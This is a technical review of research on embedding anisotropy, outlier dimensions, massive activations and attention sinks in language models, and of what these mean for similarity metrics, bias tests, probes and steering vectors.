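### Nineteen encoders and nineteen metrics

These results come from a few small models and don't settle when a researcher should distrust cosine. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) compared nineteen similarity metrics on nineteen encoders, models that turn a text into one vector. Ten had contrastive training, which teaches a model to give similar texts a high cosine, and nine were plain language models. The encoders ranged from 22 million to 7 billion parameters. Each metric ranked sentence pairs from seven datasets, labeled for similarity, paraphrase or logical entailment. Its score was the Spearman correlation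 between its ranking and the labels, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

Parupudi calls an encoder crowded if its highest-variance coordinate holds more than 1% of the total variance. The best alternative to cosine scored an average of 0.001 higher than cosine on the ten well-spread encoders and 0.055 higher on the nine crowded ones, where cosine averaged only 0.324. Choosing the best of several metrics for each dataset could inflate this gain, but the correlation between the ranks of the two vectors' coordinates gained 0.053 on its own. Metrics that add up absolute differences gained between 0.028 and 0.051. Euclidean distance did slightly worse than cosine.

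The successful metrics limit the influence of any single coordinate. If two vectors differ by 100 in one coordinate and by 1 in each of 767 others, the large difference makes up 93% of the squared distance but only 12% of the sum of absolute differences. Rank-based metrics replace each value with its rank, so the largest value has the same effect however extreme it is.

The variance share of the largest coordinate predicted the gain with a rank correlation of 0.86 and a linear correlation of 0.95. The linear correlation was still 0.91 without GPT-2, where one coordinate holds 41% of the variance. Mean cosine was a weaker linear predictor, at 0.69, because a high mean cosine can come from an offset that doesn't change the ranking of pairs. For example, two E5-large models have a mean cosine of about 0.70, but their largest coordinate holds only 0.2% of the variance and they count as well spread.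 Qwen2.5-7B has a lower mean cosine, 0.57, but its largest coordinate holds 15% of the variance, and the best alternative gains 0.067. *IsoScore*, by Rudman, Gillman and colleagues, also rejects mean cosine as a measure of isotropy, the even spread of variance over directions, and proposes a score based on the covariance matrix, which doesn't depend on the mean.

Parupudi checked several other explanations:

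- Size does not account for the split. Among models with 7 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-7B gained 0.067 and SFR-Embedding-Mistral 0.004.
- Pooling does not account for it either, because encoders that average all tokens range from −0.001 to 0.148.
- Scaling every vector to length one changed the average gain by less than 0.001.
- The split appeared in all three kinds of task.
- The largest coordinate's share still predicted the gain, with a partial correlation of 0.93, when Parupudi held cosine's own score constant. Only one encoder was both well spread and weak at cosine, however, so the data cannot fully separate the two.

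The pooling check is weaker than it looks, because each encoder used only one pooling rule. It shows that geometry varies among encoders with the same rule, not that changing the rule would leave an encoder's geometry alone. Averaging should in fact raise the mean cosine, because it keeps the shared part of the tokens and shrinks what is specific to each. Timkey and van Schijndel's mean cosine for single tokens in GPT-2's last layer was 0.885. If the specific parts were independent, averaging 20 tokens would raise it to

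$$\frac{0.885}{0.885 + 0.115/20} \approx 0.994$$

Parupudi measured 0.996 for averaged sentences.

Training is a rival explanation that is harder to rule out, since nearly all the contrastive encoders are well spread and nearly all the plain language models are crowded. The two exceptions are E5-Mistral, which had contrastive training but is crowded and benefits from alternatives to cosine similarity, and multilingual BERT, which is a plain language model but counts as well spread and does not benefit. Parupudi concludes that geometry, not training, determines whether the alternatives help. Two exceptions are weak evidence for this, particularly because both are close to the 1% threshold, with largest-coordinate shares of 2.6% for E5-Mistral and 0.5% for multilingual BERT. Multilingual BERT also has almost the same IsoScore (0.068) as ordinary BERT (0.064), which counts as crowded.

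Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which Parupudi projected out the directions with the most variance and scored every metric again. On the crowded encoders, removing one direction cut the alternatives' advantage over cosine by 38%, removing five by 76%, and removing ten by 87%. Cosine's score rose from 0.324 to 0.417. Removing ten random directions cut the advantage by only 10%, so the loss of dimensions does not explain the result. On the well-spread encoders, removing the top ten directions lowered cosine's score by 0.014, because the top directions in those encoders carry useful information.

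Parupudi notes that this does not cleanly prove causation, because the projection also deletes whatever else lies in those directions. Removing them closed only about a third of the gap between the crowded encoders and the well-spread ones, which score 0.602 with cosine. Training for similarity probably accounts for much of the rest.

### Association tests before and after whitening

Better agreement with human ratings is one test of a correction. Another is whether it changes the conclusions of research that relies on cosine. Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, examined the Word Embedding Association Test, a common measure of social bias in embeddings. It takes two sets of target words, such as musical instruments and weapons, and two sets of attribute words, such as pleasant words $A$ and unpleasant words $B$. Each target word $w$ gets the score

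$$s(w) = \operatorname*{mean}_{a \in A} \cos(w,a) - \operatorname*{mean}_{b \in B} \cos(w,b)$$

The effect size $d$ is the difference between the two target sets' mean scores, divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

For each of seven models, Ono and colleagues estimated a whitening transformation from up to 100,000 samples and applied it before the test. Whitening lowered GPT-2's mean cosine from 0.997 to 0.001. To check whether the whitened embeddings still captured meaning, they compared cosines with human ratings of word pairs (WordSim-353) and sentence pairs (STS-B). The table gives the Spearman correlation before and after whitening for five of the models, including a version of BERT with contrastive training.

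| Model | Mean cosine before | Word pairs | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.997 | 0.263 → 0.620 | 0.428 → 0.596 |
| RoBERTa | 0.954 | 0.446 → 0.559 | 0.650 → 0.648 |
| BERT | 0.821 | 0.560 → 0.658 | 0.633 → 0.578 |
| Contrastive BERT | 0.386 | 0.718 → 0.734 | 0.840 → 0.786 |
| word2vec | 0.059 | 0.686 → 0.661 | 0.707 → 0.684 |

Whitening greatly improved sentence comparisons in GPT-2 but made them worse in three of the five models. This fits Parupudi's finding that the strongest directions are mostly noise in some encoders and useful in others.

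After whitening, 12 significant associations disappeared and 10 new ones appeared across 70 combinations of model and bias test. Eight of the 12 came from the tests that compare European-American with African-American names. GPT-2 originally associated pleasantness more with weapons than with musical instruments ($d = -0.87$), and whitening reversed this ($d = 1.05$). Its associations of mathematics and science with male terms also changed sign.

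There is reason to trust the whitened result for instruments and weapons, because studies of human reaction times reliably find the same association. Nothing in the embedding provides a similar check for the tests on names. Ono and colleagues think earlier tests overestimated the associations that disappear after whitening, but whitening shrinks every high-variance direction, including any that holds a real association. They say the mechanism is unclear and recommend publishing results with and without whitening.

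The formula for $s(w)$ also connects these tests to probes. If all vectors have length one, $s(w)$ equals the projection of $w$ onto the mean of $A$ minus the mean of $B$, so the test is a difference-of-means probe. A constant offset cancels from that difference, and dividing by the standard deviation removes any overall compression of the cosines. GPT-2's mean cosine of 0.997 therefore cannot by itself explain a reversed sign. After whitening, and ignoring differences in vector length, the score becomes

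$$(w - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\mu_A - \mu_B)$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the reference text. This has the form of the Fisher discriminant, with the covariance of general text in place of the within-class covariance. The two versions of the test can disagree for the same reason that the mean difference and the discriminant do: they treat high-variance directions differently.

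Mean cosine was again a poor predictor of where whitening would affect the results. Whitening changed the significance of five of the ten tests in GPT-2, but only one in RoBERTa, where mean cosine was 0.954, and three in word2vec, where it was 0.059.

### Centring and word frequency across models

If the shared direction held information about the texts, removing it should make different models agree less. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, measured agreement by counting how many of each item's ten nearest neighbours in one model are also among its ten nearest in another. They compared 30 sets of embeddings from language, text-embedding, image and combined text-image models. For language models, they averaged the middle-layer hidden states over all tokens.

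Subtracting each model's mean vector from its embeddings and rescaling them to length one increased agreement between every pair of models. This is probably because an item close to the mean direction has a fairly high cosine with everything, so it becomes a neighbour of many unrelated items, and the items close to the mean differ between models. Bangachev and colleagues caution that the mean is only the largest part of what is specific to each model and that other distortions may remain. Still, the result suggests that the mean direction mostly reflects the model, not the content of the text.

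They also found that language models and text-embedding models agree more about frequent words than about rare ones. They ordered English words by frequency and measured agreement in windows of 500 words. As words became rarer, agreement fell roughly in line with $f^{-1/2}$, where $f$ is a word's frequency, the rate at which estimation error shrinks with more data. The trend persisted among words that are a single token in every model and within one part of speech. They attribute it to rare words appearing too seldom in the training data for models to place them accurately.

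Word frequency could also raise agreement between the models directly, even without shared meaning. In English, a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, so the most common word is about 500 times as frequent as the 500th, while the 5,001st is only about 10% more frequent than the 5,500th. If both models encode frequency, they would share more neighbours in the first window for that reason alone, and controlling for part of speech would not fully remove the effect.

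### Whether transformers must be anisotropic

Whether better training could prevent the crowding depends on its cause. An older explanation is that rare tokens cause it. Each training step pushes the vectors of tokens that did not occur away from the current hidden state, so tokens that almost never occur all drift in the same direction.

*Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024) tested for anisotropy in models that should not have it. Models that read characters or bytes instead of word pieces were still clearly anisotropic in at least one layer, and those that also predict characters or bytes seemed even more anisotropic. In speech transformers, the mean cosine similarity was at least 0.2 in every layer of every model. Vision transformers varied. One, MiT, was isotropic, as were most convolutional image networks, which do not use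 attention.

Godey and colleagues then looked for a cause within the transformer. They added the same random vector to every input of an untrained block. At every size of the added vector, the outputs had a slightly higher mean cosine similarity than the inputs, and as the vector grew, attention concentrated on fewer tokens. Attention weights depend on dot products between a query vector for one token and key vectors for others. In saved checkpoints of a BERT model, the average query and the average key drifted along the same line during training, in the same direction in early layers and in opposite directions in late ones. They propose that training favours sharply focused attention, and that the drift helps produce it by creating large dot products.

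This account needs one more step. For a query $q$ and keys $k_j$ with mean $\bar k$,

$$q \cdot k_j = q \cdot \bar k + q \cdot (k_j - \bar k)$$

The first term is the same for every $j$, and adding the same constant to every score does not change the attention weights that softmax produces. A drift in the average key therefore cannot sharpen attention, but a drift in the average query can if the keys differ along the direction of the drift. The untrained-block experiment is consistent with this, but it does not show whether sharp attention causes the drift or results from it.

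Machina and Mercer (2024), in *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers*, report that the large Pythia models are a counterexample because their embeddings are isotropic. They attribute this to the final normalisation, which rescales the last hidden state before the model predicts a token. They also found that anisotropic models do not develop during training in the way earlier theories predicted.

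The two findings are compatible if "inherent" means a strong tendency. In the published abstract, Godey and colleagues say only that anisotropy "might actually be inherent", and MiT is an exception among their models. The final normalisation also acts after all the layers, so a model's hidden states can be isotropic at the output but crowded at the layers where researchers add steering vectors. Training settings also affect the geometry. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) finds that larger batches consistently raise a model's effective rank, a measure of how many directions it uses, and that lower weight decay (a penalty on large weights) reduces it. Neither change had a consistent effect on performance.

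### Whether anisotropy does harm

Many papers treat anisotropy as a defect. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) gives theoretical arguments that it is a problem, and Fihey, Labeau and Mozharovskyi note in *Enhancing Two Steps Textual Anomaly Detection through Anisotropy Mitigation* that the geometry of embeddings can hinder methods that detect unusual texts by distance.

Rudman and Eickhoff (2023), in *Stable Anisotropic Regularization*, found the opposite for fine-tuning, where more isotropy tended to lower performance and less tended to raise it. They built a version of IsoScore that works as a training penalty and can push a model towards either more or less isotropy, then used it to fine-tune BERT and two smaller relatives on nine language tasks. With the penalty tuned to reduce isotropy, the models beat ordinary fine-tuning in 21 of 27 comparisons, tied in one and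 lost in five.

The gains were small. BERT's score on a question-answering task rose from 87.0 to 87.8, and many other differences were smaller than the variation between random seeds. The penalty also had two extra settings to tune, which gave it an advantage over the baseline. The trend across penalty strengths is more informative, as forcing the models towards isotropy usually hurt performance. Rudman and Eickhoff limit their conclusion to fine-tuning, which allows few steps for reorganising a model, and leave open what would happen if isotropy were enforced from the start of training.

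We should expect some conflict between even variance and good classification, because a classifier works well when texts with the same label form tight, separate clusters, and such clusters make variance uneven. Suppose two equally common classes each have variance 1 in every direction, and their means are 10 apart. The total variance is then $1 + 10^2/4 = 26$ along the line between the means and 1 in every other direction. Whitening, which rescales the variance to 1 in every direction, would shrink the gap between the means from 10 to about 2. A concept that strongly separates texts therefore causes anisotropy, and evening out the variance also reduces that separation.

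*Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers* (2024) develops this conflict formally. According to its discussion of limitations, the proof concerns the best possible arrangement of the vectors, not how a trained model performs on new data. Enforcing isotropy might even improve that performance by keeping a model from overfitting to one set of labels.

Much of the disagreement about whether anisotropy is harmful arises because researchers use the vectors differently. A trained classifier can give a high-variance coordinate a small weight, so anisotropy does it little harm, but cosine similarity has no weights to adjust. Anisotropy can therefore be harmless in fine-tuning and damaging when a researcher compares raw hidden states.

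### From similarity scores to steering and training

Probing is the closest of the three uses of a concept direction to what these benchmarks measure. A probe that takes the cosine between a raw hidden state and a direction can fail in the same way that cosine fails on sentence pairs. The association tests are probes of this kind. Most of the plain language models that alignment researchers study also belong to Parupudi's crowded group.

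Improvements on a similarity benchmark say much less about a steering vector. Centring has no effect on a difference of means, although it is the step that repairs many similarity scores. Standardising cancels too if one converts the result back to the model's own scale. With $S$ for the diagonal matrix of standard deviations,

$$S\left(S^{-1}\mu_+ - S^{-1}\mu_-\right) = \mu_+ - \mu_-$$

The same holds for whitening whenever the transformation has an inverse. With either method, the steering vector changes only if one adds the standardised or whitened difference without converting it back. Removing the top components does change the vector, because the deletion has no inverse. Similarity benchmarks cannot show whether either change improves steering, because they evaluate embeddings without having the model generate text.

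Rudman and Eickhoff provide more direct evidence about losses. They also fine-tuned their models with an older penalty that adds the mean cosine between hidden states to the usual loss. The models lowered this mean cosine by moving the mean of their last-layer states to zero, mostly along a single coordinate. The variance stayed as uneven as before, with isotropy scores of 0.004 to 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1. Rewarding a high mean cosine instead moved the mean further from zero. The algebra allows a model to satisfy a cosine loss by changing the part that all texts share, and the models in these experiments did so. But this penalty has no term that holds any hidden state in place, whereas circuit breakers also penalize changes to the states of harmless texts, so moving a shared mean would increase the circuit-breaker loss more.

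## Ablation studies of outlier dimensions and massive activations

A coordinate that distorts similarity scores may still help the model predict text. Researchers test this by ablation. They replace the coordinate with zero or its average value while the model runs, and measure how much worse the model's predictions get.

### Zeroing outlier dimensions in the last layer

Macocco and colleagues gave eight models 50,000 Wikipedia passages of 100 words each and measured how often each model's top next-token prediction was correct. Using their median-based rule, they found 4 to 38 outlier dimensions per model in the last layers, then set them to zero.

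| Model | Outlier dimensions | Accuracy, intact → zeroed | Distinct tokens predicted, intact → zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| pythia-12b | 36 | 43.0% → 34.3% | 7,504 → 11,116 |
| mistral-7b | 28 | 46.6% → 41.9% | 6,334 → 7,098 |
| llama3-8b | 12 | 49.2% → 41.8% | 8,034 → 12,030 |
| olmo2-13b | 24 | 52.1% → 41.0% | 8,317 → 13,320 |
| qwen-14b | 38 | 49.9% → 32.2% | 8,171 → 11,233 |
| stable-12b | 23 | 49.4% → 30.2% | 8,029 → 1,821 |
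| opt-13b | 4 | 42.7% → 42.5% | 7,911 → 9,026 |
| gemma-9b | 6 | 48.4% → 48.0% | 8,229 → 8,539 |

Zeroing the same number of random coordinates never changed accuracy by more than 0.1 points.

Most of the models predicted a larger number of distinct tokens after the ablation, which suggests that the outlier dimensions had been biasing predictions toward a small set of tokens. The reverse experiment supports this. With everything except its 36 outlier dimensions set to zero, pythia-12b predicted only 195 distinct tokens across the 50,000 passages, and it predicted "the" for 15,272 of them. It was still right 4.7% of the time, because "the" and "a" make up 7.5% of the correct answers. When 36 random dimensions were kept instead, accuracy stayed below 0.1%.

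The mechanism is simple because the last layer feeds almost directly into the output. The output matrix has one row $u_t$ for each token $t$ in the vocabulary, and the token's logit is the dot product of that row with the final hidden state $h$. If $O$ is the set of outlier dimensions, the logit splits into two sums:

$$o_t = \sum_{i \in O} u_{t,i}\,h_i + \sum_{i \notin O} u_{t,i}\,h_i$$

In many outlier dimensions, the entries of the output matrix correlate with how common each token is. Since the hidden state's value $h_i$ in these dimensions is large on most inputs, the outlier dimensions together add a nearly constant bonus to the logits of common tokens. For the tokens that gain most in pythia-12b, this bonus is about as large as the contribution of the other 5,084 coordinates together. The bonus remains even when a common word would be wrong. For example, when pythia-12b predicts "States",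 the outlier dimensions still add about 5 to the logit of "the", but the other coordinates outweigh them.

However, the bonus is not perfectly constant. The values of many outlier dimensions also correlate, positively or negatively, with the frequency of the token the model is about to predict. A last-layer difference of means could therefore pick up word frequency if a common word is likely to follow the texts in one contrast set but not those in the other.

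Three models do not fit this account. In opt-13b and gemma-9b, the contributions of the outlier dimensions to the logits roughly cancel, so zeroing them reduces performance only slightly. In stable-12b, zeroing them reduces performance by 19 points but makes the predictions less varied, and Macocco and colleagues do not identify what these dimensions do in that model. They also cite earlier work on BERT in which removing extreme dimensions made common words more frequent among the predictions, the opposite of their result. That work, however, used a different kind of model and a different criterion.

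Checkpoints of pythia-12b show that a model can have outlier dimensions before it depends on them. After 4,000 training steps, the model had 38 outlier dimensions, and zeroing them lowered accuracy by 0.4 points. By the end of training it had 36, and zeroing them lowered accuracy by 8.7 points. Measuring the size of the coordinates would not have revealed this change in the model's dependence on them.

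### Massive activations as constants

Setting a coordinate to zero removes both its average value and its variation between texts, so Macocco and colleagues' experiment cannot separate the effects of the two. Sun and colleagues separated them for massive activations. When they zeroed the few massive activations in the layer where these first appear, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, increased enormously. When they instead replaced the same values with their averages over many texts, perplexity and accuracy on five question-answering benchmarks hardly changed, which suggests that performance depends on the values being large but little on how they vary between texts.

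This matters for steering vectors because chance can produce a difference of about 20 between the contrast sets in such a coordinate. A component of that size probably has little effect on the model's output. The experiment does not cover larger shifts, such as those from multiplying the vector by a high steering strength.

The outlier dimensions in the table are distinct from massive activations, which occur mostly in the middle layers. Macocco and colleagues found no massive activations in the last layers of their eight models.

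### From the first token to an attention sink

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* traces how massive activations arise in Llama and Qwen models and how they produce attention sinks, tokens that draw a large share of attention whatever their content. At the first token, the process has five steps:

1. The first token can attend only to itself, so each attention block applies the same fixed linear map to it in every text. In the early layers, this map turns its hidden state towards a particular direction $s$.
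2. One or two early feed-forward blocks strongly amplify this direction. For an affected coordinate $k$ and a normalised state $\tilde h$, the block's output is roughly $\lambda_k (s \cdot \tilde h)^2$, where $\lambda_k$ is very large. The affected coordinates share nearly the same $s$, so they spike together and in fixed proportions.
3. What later layers add to these coordinates is typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the spike, which therefore survives until a block near the end adds roughly its negative.
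4. Before each attention block, normalisation divides the state by its length. In a state with 4,096 coordinates, a spike of 2,557 becomes about 64, while an ordinary value of 0.2 shrinks to about 0.005. Without the spike, the ordinary value would become about 1. What remains is nearly the same vector in every text.
5. Attention compares a query vector from each token with key vectors from the tokens before it. A nearly constant state gives a nearly constant key, and in some heads most queries lie closer to this key than to any other, so most of the attention goes to the first token.

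A sink is useful because a head's attention weights must add up to one even when no earlier token is relevant. The first token is always available to receive the excess weight.

The identity of the first token has little effect on whether it produces a spike. In each of seven models, more than 98% of the vocabulary produced a spike in first position, but the same tokens rarely did so later in a text. Full stops and line breaks can produce spikes in a similar way because in early layers they attend mostly to themselves. *House of Cards* (2024) reports an exception in Mistral-7B, where the spike is at the first full stop, or at the special start token if the text begins with one. Including a start token in a prompt can therefore change which hidden states contain a massive activation.

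Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined Qwen3-4B in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*. The activation spike appeared at layer 7, and from there through the middle layers, the first token's hidden state stayed almost the same across layers and inputs. Qwen3-4B has no start token, so a fixed input vector cannot explain why the state is so constant.

*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) tested the causal link in LLaMA3 8B by removing the feed-forward block's contribution to the first token in the layer where the spike arises. This eliminated the attention sinks and also stopped the hidden states of a prompt from lining up almost entirely along one direction in the middle layers. The entropy of the states, which is low when few directions dominate, stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02.

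If the first of 100 tokens has a hidden state of length 2,557 and the others have length 13, the first supplies more than 99% of the total squared length. A middle-layer measurement that pools all tokens may therefore mostly reflect the first token. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found a matching pattern across models. Where the middle layers had very large activations, one or two principal components explained between 50% and 90% of the variance, while hundreds were needed in models whose activations grew gradually.

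### Architectures with smaller spikes

Training models from scratch shows that a good model doesn't need massive activations, even if setting them to zero breaks a model that already has them. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, changing one design choice at a time. The sink ratio in the table measures how widespread attention sinks are.

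| Design | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| The same, with input normalisation only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| A squashing function on each coordinate in place of normalisation | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Attention gate that depends on the hidden state | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
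| Attention gate with fixed values | 10.1 | 42.2% | 1,922 |
| Training loss only after the first 1,024 tokens | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

Perplexity barely changes between designs, so massive activations are not necessary for predicting text well. They are also separable from attention sinks. Changing the normalisation shrinks the massive activations but leaves the sinks in place, while training only on late positions removes most sinks and makes the massive activations ten times as large.

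The gate in the fifth row comes from *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025). It multiplies each coordinate of an attention head's output $y$ by a number between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the current hidden state $x$:

$$\tilde y = \sigma(W_g x) \odot y$$

Here $W_g$ is a learned matrix, $\sigma$ maps each number to between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. A head can now output almost nothing by setting its gate values near 0, so no token has to absorb surplus attention.

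Kim, Shin and Park (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, measured the effect of gating in a Qwen model with 1 billion parameters. Over sixteen passages of 512 tokens, the largest coordinate was 17,536 in the ordinary version and 378 in the gated one. They also trained Pythia-410M with and without the gate. The gate reduced the largest activation, averaged over layers, from 320 to 67 and the share of attention on the first token from 8.4% to 1.3%. Gating also had this effect in a larger model, with 15 billion parameters. According to Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, it reduced first-token attention in the original work from 46.7% to 4.8% and the mean largest activation from about 1,053 to 94.

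In Rizwan and colleagues' own models, which have only about a million parameters, the gate halved the largest activations but had no clear effect on sinks. After a short training run, these gates were mostly open, with an average value of 0.686, compared with 0.116 in the large model. Models this small are poor evidence of what a mechanism does at full scale.

Several other designs reduce massive activations without removing sinks. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* reports this effect from adding a gate to the value vectors, which contain the information that attention passes between tokens. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) reports the same result from weakening the gradients that flow through those vectors during training. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) also finds strong sinks without large activations.

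The gradient result suggests that sinks cause spikes during training. Many later tokens attend to the first one, so their gradients accumulate on its value vector, and the massive activation may develop in response. In Kim and colleagues' ungated Pythia model, the first token's value gradient was 25 times the average for other tokens, compared with about 6 times in the gated model. The LLaMA3 experiment, where removing the spike abolished the sink, is compatible with this explanation because it tested a trained model that had already learned to use the spike.

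Evidence on Attention Residuals, which let a layer draw selectively on the outputs of earlier layers, is contradictory. *Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals* (2026) finds that they made both sinks and outliers worse in LLaMA-3.2-1B. Adding Attention Residuals to the tiny models of Rizwan and colleagues lowered the average peak from 98 to 39, but neither model in that comparison had learned its task.

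Kim and colleagues also tested how massive activations affect linear probes by training them to predict the next token from each layer of the two Qwen models. After a short training run on raw hidden states, the ungated model's probes in layers 8 to 28 did worse than a uniform guess over the vocabulary. Standardising each coordinate before training removed most of the gap between the two models, and training longer at a lower learning rate removed nearly all of the rest. The hidden states contained the information, but a few huge coordinates made the probes hard to train. A probe's poor performance in a model with massive activations is therefore weak evidence that the hidden state lacks the concept.

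### Measurements on recent open-weight models

Much of the detailed work on the mechanism behind massive activations uses Llama 2 and models of similar age. In *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) ran 5,000 texts through 24 newer checkpoints and found massive activations in 20 of them. They counted an activation as massive if its value was above 100 and more than 1,000 times the median magnitude in the same hidden state.

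Massive activations vary widely in size between models. The largest was 696,320 in Gemma-3-27B, 43,008 in gpt-oss-20b and 35,328 in Qwen3-32B, but only in the hundreds to low thousands in the Qwen3.5 family. Larger models within a family usually had larger peaks, but the differences between families were much greater. Two mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token, had peaks 14 and 23 times lower than ordinary models of similar total size, though with only two pairs to compare, other differences in training could also explain the gap.

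In three sizes of Qwen2.5, instruction tuning changed the middle-layer plateau in massive activation magnitude by at most about 1%. Massive activations measured in a base model are therefore a reasonable guide to those in its chat version, at least in this family.

Gated attention can remove massive activations but leave an outlier dimension. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) found this in Qwen3-Next, where the largest activation was only 38.5 but coordinate 1572 was still larger than all others across tokens. The paper argues that such coordinates have a function, because a large value in one coordinate increases the length of the state, so normalisation shrinks the rest. It also reports no massive activations in GPT-OSS, which conflicts with Chen and colleagues' figure unless the two papers tested different versions.

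Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, combines gated attention with Attention Residuals and layers that replace ordinary attention with a running state. Rizwan and colleagues note that the model's technical report gives benchmark scores but no measurements of sinks or activations.

### Measuring without a coordinate and deleting it

A large coordinate can carry a surface statistic and still be necessary to the model, so the effect of a correction depends on where one applies it. Leaving the last-layer outlier dimensions out of a cosine similarity changes only the measurement, but setting them to zero while the model ran lowered llama3-8b's accuracy by 7 points. A loss that rewards low cosine similarity between final hidden states could do similar damage if it shrinks these coordinates, because that would also shrink the boost they give common words.

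Removing a coordinate from a steering vector is much safer than removing it from the model. If $v_i = 0$, then $h + \alpha v$ leaves $h_i$ unchanged, so whatever depends on that value still works. However, the vector may lose part of the concept if the concept uses that coordinate.

An ablation can also weaken the signal from a massive activation without deleting it. Shi and colleagues left the spike in the hidden state but masked some of the coordinates that normalisation amplifies most before they reach attention. In a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, this raised scores on five benchmarks by 0.1 to 0.9 points. These small gains show that a model can tolerate a weaker spike signal even when zeroing the spike would ruin its performance.

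Massive activations also make steering uneven across tokens. Suppose a steering vector has length 13, the same as an ordinary hidden state, and is perpendicular to the states it is added to. It rotates an ordinary state by 45 degrees, but a first-token state of length 2,557 by only 0.3 degrees. The next block receives only each state's direction, so adding the vector at every position barely changes what it receives from the first token, and the attention sink probably remains.

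The layer matters as much as the type of correction. Researchers usually steer in the middle layers, where massive activations are present, but most last-layer outlier dimensions are not outliers there. The link to word frequency also depends on the output matrix, which is applied only to the final hidden state. The fact that a large coordinate in the last layer encodes frequency therefore does not imply that one in layer 15 does.

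Large coordinates in earlier layers can still be essential, but this varies between models. *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied LLaDA-8B, which generates text by filling in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. Coordinate 3848 is up to five times as large as the next largest at every position through the early and middle layers, and removing it made the model repeat itself whatever the prompt. Removing the largest coordinate in Llama-3.1-8B reduced accuracy only slightly. Anyone who wants to delete a coordinate at a steering layer therefore has to test the effect in that model and at that layer.

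## Controlled experiments on what steering vectors pick up

Ablations show which coordinates a model needs, but a steering vector may have only small components along them. To find out what a vector contains and whether it matters, researchers vary how they build the vector and compare the outputs. In the cleanest experiment, they add a known fault to the contrast data.

### A planted topic

When *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* skewed its contrast data towards a single topic, the steering vector shifted towards that topic and its AxBench score fell by 46%. AxBench uses a language model to rate each answer from 0 to 2 for how well it includes the concept, for relevance to the instruction and for fluency. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer about the wrong subject scores badly even if it contains the concept.

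The paper's remedy, contrastive covariance steering, needs texts labelled by concept but no topic labels. It has five steps:

1. Average the hidden states over all tokens of each text, then over all texts of each concept $c$, to get $\mu_c$. The average of these concept means is the grand mean $\mu_G$.
2. Take $\delta_t = \mu_t - \mu_G$ as the starting vector for the target concept $t$.
3. Compute each concept's scatter around the grand mean, $S_c = \Sigma_c + \delta_c\delta_c^\top$, where $\Sigma_c$ is the covariance within the concept.
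4. Subtract the average scatter of the other concepts, with a weight $r$: $A_t = S_t - r\,\bar S_{\text{other}}$.
5. Find the $k$ eigenvectors of $A_t$ with the largest eigenvalues and project $\delta_t$ onto the space they span.

The leading eigenvectors are directions in which the target's texts lie far from the grand mean and the other concepts' texts do not. In a two-dimensional example, the first coordinate is the concept, the second is the topic, and the starting vector is (2, 3), which has a cosine of 0.83 with the topic axis. The target's texts have variance 1 in both coordinates, while the other concepts' texts are centred on the grand mean with variance 1 in the concept and 12 in the topic. Keeping only the leading eigenvector lowers the cosine with the topic axis to 0.53 if $r = 1$ and to 0.12 if $r = 5$. But if the other concepts' texts also had variance 1 in the topic, the leading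 eigenvector would be the starting vector, and the cosine would stay at 0.83. The method can therefore remove a confound only if the other concepts' texts vary along it. It would probably miss one that appears only in the target's data, such as the wording of a refusal template.

In the planted test, the projection reduced the cosine with the topic direction from 0.849 to 0.071 and raised the score from 0.306 to 0.543, which is 88% of the same method's score on balanced data. Deleting the topic direction using the true labels gave a similar score of 0.583.

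This experiment tests the second and third links, because it shows that the topic entered the vector and that the output got worse. However, the deliberately introduced flaw is a confound in the data, not anisotropy.

The main benchmark used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B on four tasks: AxBench, personality traits, emotions and TruthfulQA, which tests whether answers are true and informative. Contrastive covariance steering beat six other steering methods in all 12 combinations of model and task. In Gemma, it scored 0.84 on AxBench, compared with 0.48 for the ordinary difference of means. Asking for the concept in the prompt did better on AxBench, at 1.03, but worse on the other three tasks. Human raters ranked five of the methods in the same order as the language-model judge did.

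Some of the lead comes from tuning $k$ and $r$ for each concept, which raised AxBench scores by 0.14–0.19. With both settings fixed in advance, the method still won 10 of the 12 comparisons.

The paper also tested the two parts of the method separately. On AxBench, the projection raised the score of an ordinary difference-of-means vector by 0.28 to 0.36 and that of the grand-mean vector by 0.17 to 0.19. Even without the projection, the grand-mean vector scored higher than the ordinary one. That part of the gain comes from better contrast data, not from a correction to the geometry, because the grand-mean vector subtracts the mean over many concepts instead of the mean of concept-free texts. The paper calls this step centring, but subtracting the same vector from both contrast sets would leave the difference between their means unchanged.

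The projection's share is harder to attribute to a single cause. An outlier dimension that varies widely in every concept's texts also has a large scatter among the other concepts, so a weight above 1 tends to suppress it in the vector. The tuned weights on AxBench were often well above 1. The method may therefore suppress both outlier dimensions and confounds, and the benchmark does not separate the two effects.

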